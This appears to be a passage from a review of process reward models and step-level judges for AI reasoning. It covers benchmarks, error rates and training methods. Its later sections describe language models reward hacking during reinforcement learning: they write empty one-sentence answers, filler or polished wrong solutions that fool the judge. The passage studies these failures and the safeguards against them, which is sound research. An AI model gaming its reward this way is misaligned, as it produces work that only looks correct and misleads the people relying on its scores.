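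A judge should also accept valid methods other than the usual one. Someone could solve the puzzle with Euler's formula for networks drawn on a flat surface, which gives the number of enclosed regions as edges minus corners plus one. Five points give 10 corners (the points and 5 crossings) and 25 edges (5 arcs of the circle and 20 pieces of chord), so there are 25 − 10 + 1 = 16 regions. A judge with a marking scheme for the usual derivation might reject this solution. Ren and colleagues' audit similarly flagged the search for six consecutive primes, although finding the matching product proved the answer.

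Long traces make even a small error rate expensive. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, then

share of flawless 20-step solutions flagged = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently at each step, it will flag 99.4% of flawless 100-step solutions. To flag only 5% of flawless 20-step solutions, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.26% of sound steps. False alarms also make real errors harder to locate. If the first error is at step 15 and the judge would catch it 90% of the time, it must first pass fourteen sound steps, so it correctly locates the error in only 44% of such solutions.

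In practice a judge's mistakes cluster. A judge that wrongly rejects step 3 because of the solution's notation will probably reject step 4 for the same reason, so it flags fewer flawless solutions than the formula predicts. But clustered mistakes are worse for training than random ones, which mostly add noise, because a judge that keeps rejecting one valid method teaches the model to avoid it.

### Benchmarks for judges of steps

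ProcessBench, the test that exposed the weakness of continuation labels, contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote to problems from four mathematics collections. They average 7.56 steps, and human annotators marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A judge's score is

score = 2 × E × S / (E + S)

where E is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and S is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 0, and one with E = 60% and S = 90% scores 72.

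*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5 and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter one scored 78.3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training as a judge. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues find that a language model's skill as a judge is closely related to its own reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and programming. Today's leading models should therefore do considerably better than these results from early 2025.

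PRMBench, also from 2025, plants predefined types of errors in solutions to MATH problems. These include redundant steps and circular arguments as well as false statements. The benchmark also checks whether a judge treats different correct solutions to the same problem alike. Planted errors let researchers test judges on each type of error separately, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

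In their audit, Ren and colleagues asked a more recent panel of models to spot shortcuts in solutions that often had right answers, a task closer to the circle puzzle. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions without one. These error rates matter most where shortcuts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 solutions contained a shortcut, the panel would flag 61 of those and 153 of the other 900, so about seven in ten flags would be false. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the panel's apparent mistakes may have been the experts'.

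### Judges that reason about each step

Most process reward models read a step and output a number. A reasoning model can instead write an analysis before giving its verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* tests this by asking a reasoning model to judge each step separately. The model is given the problem and the solution up to that step, looks for flaws in the step, and finishes with a 1 or a 0. The researchers also tried a single reading of the whole solution, and a majority vote over eight such readings. The table shows the ProcessBench scores.

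| Judge | One reading | Vote over eight readings | Each step separately | Each step, with eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Judging each step works better than judging the whole solution eight times, and it takes about as much computation because the solutions have about eight steps. Using both methods takes around sixty calls per solution. With that much computation, 32-billion-parameter models beat the 72-billion-parameter process reward model, although nobody had trained them to judge.

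On primary-school problems, however, judging each step separately lowered the larger DeepSeek model's score from 83.9 to 80.3. This may be because a single reading already catches most errors in easy problems, so judging steps separately mainly adds chances to flag a sound step as wrong. The score rose to 86.6 with voting on each step, which removes many of these random false alarms.

The researchers also compared judges that assess every step with judges that give one verdict on the whole solution, counting a solution as correct if its final answer was right. The step judges had higher precision (a larger share of the solutions they accepted were correct) but lower recall (they accepted fewer of the correct solutions). Their false-positive rates were 3.8% and 3.5% for the two model sizes. Step judges therefore suit a developer who has plenty of solutions and wants to keep bad ones out, but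 they are less suitable for reinforcement learning on hard problems, where a rare success may be the only useful rollout in its group.

Some of the lost recall may come from step judges correctly rejecting flawed reasoning. A judge that rejects the doubling solution is right about the reasoning, but this test counts the rejection as a mistake because the final answer, 16, is correct. The comparison can't show how many of the rejected solutions were like this.

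The two kinds of verdict seem to complement each other. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose among eight solutions, it picked a right answer 50.3% of the time with step verdicts, 51.1% with whole-solution verdicts, and 52.0% with the average of the two. A single attempt was right 38.2% of the time. The combined judge also helped with multiple-choice questions in economics, engineering and law, where its choices averaged 58.3% correct. The best score-only model averaged 55.1%, even though it chose from 64 candidates instead of eight. But on law questions answered by a Llama model, a score-only model was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the combined judge.

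### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal state might show signs of an error that can't be seen in its text. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test this in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, using a framework called AutoMeco. They compute a confidence score for each step from signals such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Two of the six signals track how the network's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer.

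Ma and colleagues measure the chance that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An uninformative signal would score 50%. The best combination of model and signal reached 72% on primary-school problems, 66% on MATH problems and 65% on a harder set. These figures include an adjustment that also uses later steps' scores. The adjustment helped in about two thirds of cases.

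These signals would make poor judges on their own. If a developer set the threshold so that 95% of correct steps passed, at least 70% of incorrect steps would also pass on the easiest set, and at least 88% on the hardest. Ma and colleagues used an Alibaba process reward model to label the steps, so these numbers themselves depend on another judge. They tested only three small models, none of them a reasoning model.

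Internal signals don't require a second model to read the solution, so developers could use them to decide where to apply a more careful judge. But these signals mostly measure uncertainty, and a model can be confident and wrong. For example, after finding counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8, a model may well be most confident in the unproven claim that the count keeps doubling.

### A second check on the judge's criticisms

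A judge that explains its scores can still give the right score for the wrong reason. For example, an expert might give a proof 0 because of a fatal gap, while the judge gives it 0 because it wrongly claims that the proof misses a case. A reward for matching the expert's score would count this judgment as perfect. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, addresses this by training another model to check the judge's criticism.

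The first model, the verifier, reads a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and training at first rewarded the verifier for agreeing with them:

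score match = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Experts then assessed the verifier's criticisms, and DeepSeek used their assessments to train the second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults in the list exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

verifier reward = format × score match × quality of the criticism

where format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. In the example of the missing case, the score match is still 1, but the criticism is worthless, so the verifier earns little or nothing. DeepSeek reports that the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality marks, so the rise may partly reflect a verifier that had learned what the meta-verifier likes.

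A third model, the prover, writes the proofs. It also has to criticise and score its own work as the verifier would:

prover reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The verifier sets the proof score. The self-assessment score is high when the prover gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and its criticisms are valid. A prover that submits a worthless proof and convincingly says so receives 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. The best strategy is to find the faults, fix them, and truthfully report any that remain. For the five-point puzzle, a good verifier would give a score of 0 to a proof by doubling, even though its conclusion is true, so this reward distinguishes between the two solvers.

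The second check catches faults that the verifier invented or exaggerated, but not faults that it missed, because the check only covers the faults that the verifier lists. DeepSeek therefore runs the verifier on each new proof many times, and labels the proof as perfect only if the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults.

Repeated reading needs the second check because extra readings raise false alarms as well as catching more errors. In a hypothetical case, one reading has a 30% chance of noticing a certain error and a 10% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof. Eight independent readings would have a 94% chance of noticing the error, but they would also wrongly reject 57% of sound proofs. A meta-verifier that dismissed nine out of ten invented faults would lower this to 8%. Extra readings don't help with an error that the verifier never notices, and because DeepSeek built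 both judges from its own models, they may well have the same blind spots.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. With a lot of computation per problem, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. So a learned judge of informal proofs can be good enough to train a very strong prover, although these results don't show how much the second check contributed.

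### What a formal proof checker settles

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of false alarms. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the rules, the axioms and earlier results. It checks ten thousand steps as reliably as ten. The proof's style does not affect the result, and the kernel accepts any valid method, including one that uses Euler's formula. However, it is stricter than a human reader, because it rejects a correct argument that leaves out a step any mathematician could fill in.

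Lean doesn't measure a proof's efficiency or insight. It accepts a proof that works through thousands of cases one by one just as it accepts one that explains the result in ten lines. A developer who wants the second kind has to use another judge to score those qualities.

The checker also doesn't verify that the formal theorem is the intended one. In the circle puzzle, an author might define regions(n) as C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1 and then prove that regions(5) = 16. Lean would accept the proof, which is a single calculation, but the proof would establish nothing about circles, because the definition already assumes the formula that needed proving. Smaller slips can also make a statement true in Lean but false on paper. For example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them.

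A fallible judge therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is much easier than reading a whole proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. Most reasoning, however, has no formal version. In Ren and colleagues' thallium problem, a formal checker could confirm that thallium sulfate is 81% metal, but the list of other salts to rule out has to come from chemistry.

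### Judging research without an answer key

Research proposals have no answer key. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a proposal's method is viable before anyone spends time and computing power on it. The benchmark contains 1,099 real proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' assessments. For 327 of them, experts also judged the proposal alone, which helps show how much anyone could have known in advance.

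*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements with another researcher. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preference in 60%.

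With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance, and only just. The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. The lowest-scoring model matched the researchers' preference in about 41% of pairs. This below-chance score may be bad luck, or it may come from a consistent preference for something the researchers dislike.

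Baig and colleagues found signs of such preferences. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test included only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

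The models had to predict opinions on which the researchers themselves often differed. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of judgments, counting all levels of confidence. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they were strongly confident about. Discussion alone doesn't explain this improvement, because agreement across all judgments fell slightly, to 49%. The further rise to 77% came largely from keeping only pairs with a big difference in score.

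This disagreement limits what any judge can score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% corresponds to a = 0.87, so 13% of the labels would be wrong and a flawless judge would match only 87% of them. The 53% agreement before discussion corresponds to a = 0.62, so a flawless judge would match only 62% of the labels.

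The assumption that one proposal really is better may not hold for every pair. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, and more care could fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments might settle the disagreements about expectations, but those about priorities might never end, in which case a judge can only learn whose priorities to follow. The problem is milder in everyday reasoning, but annotators' agreement in REVEAL, a benchmark of steps in commonsense reasoning, was still only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

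A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

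Models look much better when they are judged by experimental results instead of expert opinion. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. A model that matches an expert's result with half the computing power for experiments is scored as having twice the expert's "experimental taste". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert attempt at each problem.

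These results don't contradict those of *TASTE*. A model that designs experiments can correct a bad idea when the first results arrive, whereas a judge of proposals gets no such feedback. The researchers' preferences in *TASTE* may also be a poor guide to which projects would succeed. Testing that would mean carrying out both proposals in a pair, and Baig and colleagues modelled the proposals on human-written projects that allowed four months each.

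## How training exploits a process score, and the safeguards

A benchmark measures how often a judge errs on traces that models wrote without the judge's influence. In training, the judge's scores shape the traces, so if the judge overrates some rare kind of trace, the model will learn to produce more of it.

Suppose a judge gives a very high score to one wrong solution in a hundred. A test on 100 wrong solutions has a 37% chance of including none of these overrated solutions. A training step with 1,000 wrong attempts would include about ten, and the update would reinforce them because they outscore the other attempts at the same problems. After enough steps, most of the model's attempts could be wrong solutions that the judge scores very highly.

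The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the compression of many qualities into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same score, and the fabricated one may be easier to write. Strong optimisation also pushes a model towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning.

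### One update on four wrong answers

The group-relative update can reinforce a wrong answer even when the judge's scores look reasonable. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem and gets it wrong every time. A judge gives their reasoning process scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are

+1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1

Training makes the most polished wrong answer more likely. An outcome reward would have left the model unchanged, because all four attempts would have scored 0.

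A developer might try to limit the damage by giving the process score a small weight w:

reward = correctness + w × process score

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a weighted sum of this kind. Lowering the weight doesn't help in this example, because correctness is 0 for all four attempts and the weight cancels when the update divides by the standard deviation. With w = 0.01, the advantages are still +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Shrinking a length penalty doesn't help when every attempt is right, for the same reason.

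The weight does matter when at least one answer is right. If the attempt with the score of 0.4 had been correct, the polished wrong answer would have an advantage of +0.14 with a weight of 1, and −0.52 with a weight of 0.1. A low weight therefore protects the model on problems it sometimes solves, but not on problems it always fails. Skipping the division by the standard deviation lets a lower weight shrink the update on those problems, but the update still favours the polished wrong answer.

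### Training on process scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how easily process reward models can be fooled. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Alibaba's step-scoring model, and two sizes of Skywork, another open model. They first had GPT-4o edit existing solutions. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the logic or the match between question and solution. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter models.

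| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely altered either model's scores, which is the correct behavior. Both models were much less consistent in penalizing broken logic. A false assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average. Qwen's average drop was larger, but it rejected many of these solutions outright and left the scores of many others almost unchanged. Neither model reliably detected that a solution belonged to a different question. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better at this, but their averages favor Qwen.

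They then searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork model, text found using eight flawed solutions raised the average score of eight others from 0.31 to 0.92. The gain was at most 0.07 for the larger Skywork model, and Qwen's scores hardly rose. The samples are tiny, and the search used the judges' internal calculations, which a model in training can't access.

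In their third test, they used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a process score as the only reward. With the small Skywork judge, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen judge, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to stop after one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which left the judge no errors to find. The headline result, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.

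Tiwari and colleagues also estimated how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the untrained model's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained model's had 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

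The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed so low. Rephrasing an ordinary solution had lowered the score by only about 0.02 with the larger Skywork model. After training, rephrasing lowered it by 0.17 with the smaller one. If the two sizes respond to style in similar ways, the judge seemed insensitive to style earlier only because the ordinary solutions lacked the styles that inflate its scores.

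The experiment was an unusually hard test for the judges because the model could solve almost none of the problems. Nearly every group of attempts would have looked like the four wrong answers above, with no right answer to compete with the polished wrong ones. Process scores can stay useful for longer on easier problems. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with process scores alone. The judge, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, was given a reference solution and scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1.

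A judge that scores reasoning can fail in training even when it has a reference solution. In one case, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps, close to the best accuracy reached with an outcome reward, 46.3%. Then the responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the process score reached its maximum. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

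Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that empty phrases can win a high process score. Their process reward model was trained on the human labels in PRM800K and was good at finding errors. But the model trained with its scores learned to answer mathematics problems with a brief pleasantry, or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening step cannot take into account that no solution follows.

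### Rewarding an evaluator's answers to questions

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replace the step scores with questions about the whole response, such as "Is the answer correct?" or "Is the reasoning logically consistent?" An evaluator, which is another language model or the trained model itself, reads the response, and a program records the probability it gives to the desired reply. The reward in their method, RLME, is

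reward = Σ_j v_j × Σ_k w_k × log p_jk

where p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired reply to question k, and v_j and w_k are weights chosen by the developer. With one evaluator and two questions of weight 1, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give a reward of −0.80. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 give −4.71, so a response that clearly fails one question can't easily make up for it on another.

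The method needs no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts had Qwen3-4B-Base both write the answers and evaluate them, asking it only whether each answer was correct. Accuracy on primary-school problems rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of ordinary training with checked answers. They repeated the comparison six times with similar results.

With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The responses became formulaic, with repeated final answers and assurances that no other conclusion was possible. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluator models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the trained model learned to produce wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

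Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when it did so for only 1%. So few may have been enough partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives to the response being correct. An assurance that raises this probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, but if the evaluator has the correct answer and gives a wrong response a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9.

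RLME also discouraged models from justifying a supplied answer instead of solving the problem. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer with each training problem, then replaced it with a random wrong one at test time. Models rewarded for correct answers tended to justify whatever answer they received. A model rewarded using a question about whether the whole solution led logically to its answer mostly ignored the planted answer and solved over 80% of the problems.

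In another experiment, they put an evaluator's verdict and an outcome reward on the same scale and added them together. The evaluator judged whether each question's passage supported the answer. On a separate test, where passages contradict common knowledge, accuracy was 70.4% with the combined reward and 61.8% with the outcome reward alone. But average accuracy across the eight kinds of questions used in training was lower with the combined reward, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic about a passage, the combined reward led to 24.2% accuracy, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

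### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

The simplest protection against polished wrong answers is to ignore their process scores, as the formula for the Thinking Reward Model does. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this for programming. Leaving aside a small reward for using the right format, their formula is

reward = correctness + process score, if the program passes every test

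reward = 0, otherwise

If all four attempts are wrong, all four rewards are 0 and the update does nothing.

Fan and colleagues compared this gated reward with an outcome reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. Average accuracy on programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% with the outcome reward and 58.5% with the gated reward. Without the gate, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the quality of the programs stagnated. They also tried multiplying the process score by the share of tests passed, so that a partly working program earned partial credit for its reasoning, but this did worse than the strict gate. In mathematics, the gated reward raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%, although more than half of that gain came from two AIME problems.

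The judge behind these gains picked the sounder reasoning process in only 62.6% of 219 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Perhaps even a weak judge can help when it ranks only successful attempts, or perhaps part of the gain had little to do with what the judge decided.

Correctness gating still rewards polished shortcuts that reach right answers. Suppose the four attempts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 all answer 16 to the five-point circle question. The gate adds 1 to every reward, so the advantages are still +1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. If the first attempt is a confident, well-presented doubling solution and the other three are plain derivations, training reinforces doubling, whereas an outcome reward alone would have left the model unchanged.

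A right answer doesn't guarantee that a response is useful in other ways. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which added doubled process scores to the checks on answers, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to responses a program flagged as repetitive helped little, because the model repeated itself in ways the program missed. The gate also has no effect on a shortcut that the model uses but doesn't write down.

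### Filtering attempts by agreement

A developer can use the process score to choose which attempts to train on, instead of adding it to the reward. *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called PROF. It generates more attempts than it needs and averages the step scores of each one, with a deduction for attempts that have only one step or too many.

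PROF then sorts the right and wrong answers separately. It keeps the right answers with the highest process scores, along with either a random selection of the wrong answers or those with the lowest scores. It aims to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The attempts it keeps receive an ordinary outcome reward.

In the earlier example, the attempts at the circle puzzle were six derivations, six doublings and four wrong answers. Keeping eight means keeping four right and four wrong. If the process reward model scores derivations higher than doublings, all four right answers kept will be derivations. Each gets an advantage of +1, and doubling gets no reinforcement. If it scores the doublings higher because they are more polished, the filter keeps four doublings instead. Either way, the score only affects whether an attempt enters the training set. An attempt that scored 0.99 then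 counts for no more than one that scored 0.7, so the model gains less by inflating its scores.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for PROF, an outcome reward alone, and a blend of outcome and process scores.

| Model | Outcome reward | Blend | PROF, right answers filtered | PROF, both filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
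| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blend did worse than the outcome reward for every model, as responses grew longer and more repetitive. Filtering the right answers always helped, but filtering the wrong ones as well lowered the Llama model's accuracy below that of outcome training. PROF needs extra attempts and scoring, but Ye and colleagues report that it still did better than outcome training with the same amount of computation. Random filtering helped only slightly, so the process scores seem to matter.

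However, the filter misses many answers with flawed reasoning. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half with the lowest process scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, leaving flawed reasoning in about 18% of the remaining answers. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in the reasoning behind 6% of the correct test answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with an outcome reward. The rate for the untrained model was 26%, though on a different set of problems. The outcome reward therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement in reasoning, with PROF adding a little more.

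### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame much of the reward hacking on adding up step scores. Ten harmless steps worth 0.2 each total 2.0, while a sound three-step solution worth 0.6 per step totals 1.8, so a model can raise its reward by adding harmless steps. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which gives the padded solution 0.2 and the sound one 0.6.

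To do this, PURE multiplies each step's score r_i by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

T is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments. For steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the last one, and the weighted scores add up to about 0.10. The update lowers the probability of the weakest step and of the steps that led to it. Later steps have almost no effect.

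When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores, training collapsed at about step 25, even in a run that also checked some of the answers. When they instead scored each solution by its weakest step and checked no answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for ordinary outcome training, and it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. But reward hacking began at step 270, and they saw it in every run that relied on process scores alone. Their reported results come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't show the later collapse.

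Providing answers for 10% of the problems stabilised training, much as it did for Rentschler and Roberts, and raised the average score to 53.3%. This was 5 points higher than with outcome training, but 4.5 of those points came from solving nine more problems on a single 40-problem test. The same combination beat outcome training by 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.7 with the smaller mathematics model, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

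Scoring a solution by its weakest step can't prevent a model from avoiding difficult steps altogether. When Tiwari and colleagues used this score in their run with the Qwen judge, the model learned to write one empty sentence, which had no weak step to penalize. *PRPO* (2026) argues that taking the minimum also discards most of the process reward model's information about the other steps. It instead shifts the step scores by the advantage of the final outcome, so that the steps of a failed attempt all move down together.

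### Normalising the two signals separately

Tan and colleagues keep the gate but change how the scores enter the update. They calculate one advantage from correctness, using all the attempts, and another from the process scores, using only the attempts with right answers, so a wrong answer gets no process advantage. They then add the two advantages.

The circle puzzle shows how this differs from other ways of combining the signals. Suppose that, for the same sixteen attempts, the judge gives derivations a process score of 1 and doubling a score of 0.5, meaning "largely correct with minor issues". The table shows the resulting advantages.

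| Attempt | Outcome reward only | Correctness plus gated process score | Correctness times process score | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | +0.58 | +0.87 | +1.12 | +1.58 |
| Doubling | +0.58 | +0.24 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| Wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.67 | −1.44 | −1.73 |

The gated sum still reinforces doubling here, because a right answer by any method earns so much more reward than a wrong one. Separate normalisation discourages doubling the most, even though the judge only partly detected the flaw in it.

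In Tan and colleagues' experiments, separate normalisation raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.3 points over the outcome reward for each of five models. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3%, against 46.3% with the outcome reward and 46.7% with correctness multiplied by the process score. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to problems that the model answers correctly on every attempt. An outcome reward gives no training signal on these problems, and the share of attempts with no advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

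But when all the answers to a problem are right, multiplying the two signals gives exactly the same advantages as normalising them separately. So the difference in performance between the two methods must come from problems with both right and wrong answers, as in the table.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the judge's verdicts mattered, using a control much like the shuffling test suggested earlier. When they replaced the judge's scores with random ones and left everything else the same, accuracy fell below that of outcome training. Rewarding longer right answers briefly raised accuracy to 47.0%, but it later dropped to 40.5%, while the run with the judge ended at 49.7%. This is good evidence that the content of the judge's verdicts produced the gain. With a stronger judge and a finer scale, accuracy rose further, to 54.7%.

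In the length experiment, the model got worse even though only right answers could earn the bonus for length. If the judge in the circle puzzle scored doubling above derivation, the first two rows of the table would swap, and separate normalisation would discourage derivation more than any other method. The judge had agreed with human annotators on 94.6% of a sample of right answers, but the sample came from a model that hadn't yet learned to raise its scores from the judge. After training with the judge, 47.7% of the model's right answers included an explicit check, compared with 22.7% after outcome training. Some of those checks may catch errors, but others may only resemble the careful work that the judge rewards.

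### Retraining the judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the model's writing moves away from the examples the judge was trained on. Developers can respond by collecting new traces during training, labelling them, and retraining the judge. In the example of the four wrong answers, the attempt that scored 0.9 would become a training example with a low label, and similar polished attempts would then score lower.

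The difficulty is getting the labels. When a solution's answer is wrong, an answer key can supply the label automatically. PRIME, which gets step scores from an outcome reward model, uses answer-key labels to keep its scoring model up to date. But an answer key labels the doubling solution as a success, so retraining on that label could strengthen the judge's mistake. Correcting that mistake requires a person or a better judge to review solutions with right answers, preferably the highest-scoring ones, since training reinforces those.

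There is little direct evidence on retraining the evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts compared a fixed evaluator with one that changed with the model it evaluated, and found little difference in accuracy. However, the changing evaluator was the current version of the model being trained, and nobody corrected its errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until both miss the same errors. Tiwari and colleagues recommend training evaluators on solutions with deliberately broken logic, which would help with an evaluator's known weaknesses but not with those the model discovers later.

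### Judges kept out of training

A held-out judge is one whose scores don't affect the reward. Developers use it to score samples from time to time and compare its scores with those of the judge used in training. If the training judge's average rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the held-out judge's stays at 0.6, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge. Ye and colleagues' audit with Claude is an example, since they didn't use Claude in their filtering. It found a small improvement, from 8% flawed to 6%, and that result is more trustworthy than a rise in the scores that PROF itself used.

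Two judges can still make the same mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts's trained model fooled most of the four evaluators at once, and a fifth might well have accepted the same solutions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining judges with different weaknesses, because training against Skywork led to elaborate wrong solutions and training against Qwen led to empty ones. Each judge might reject the solutions that fool the other, but the researchers didn't test the combination.

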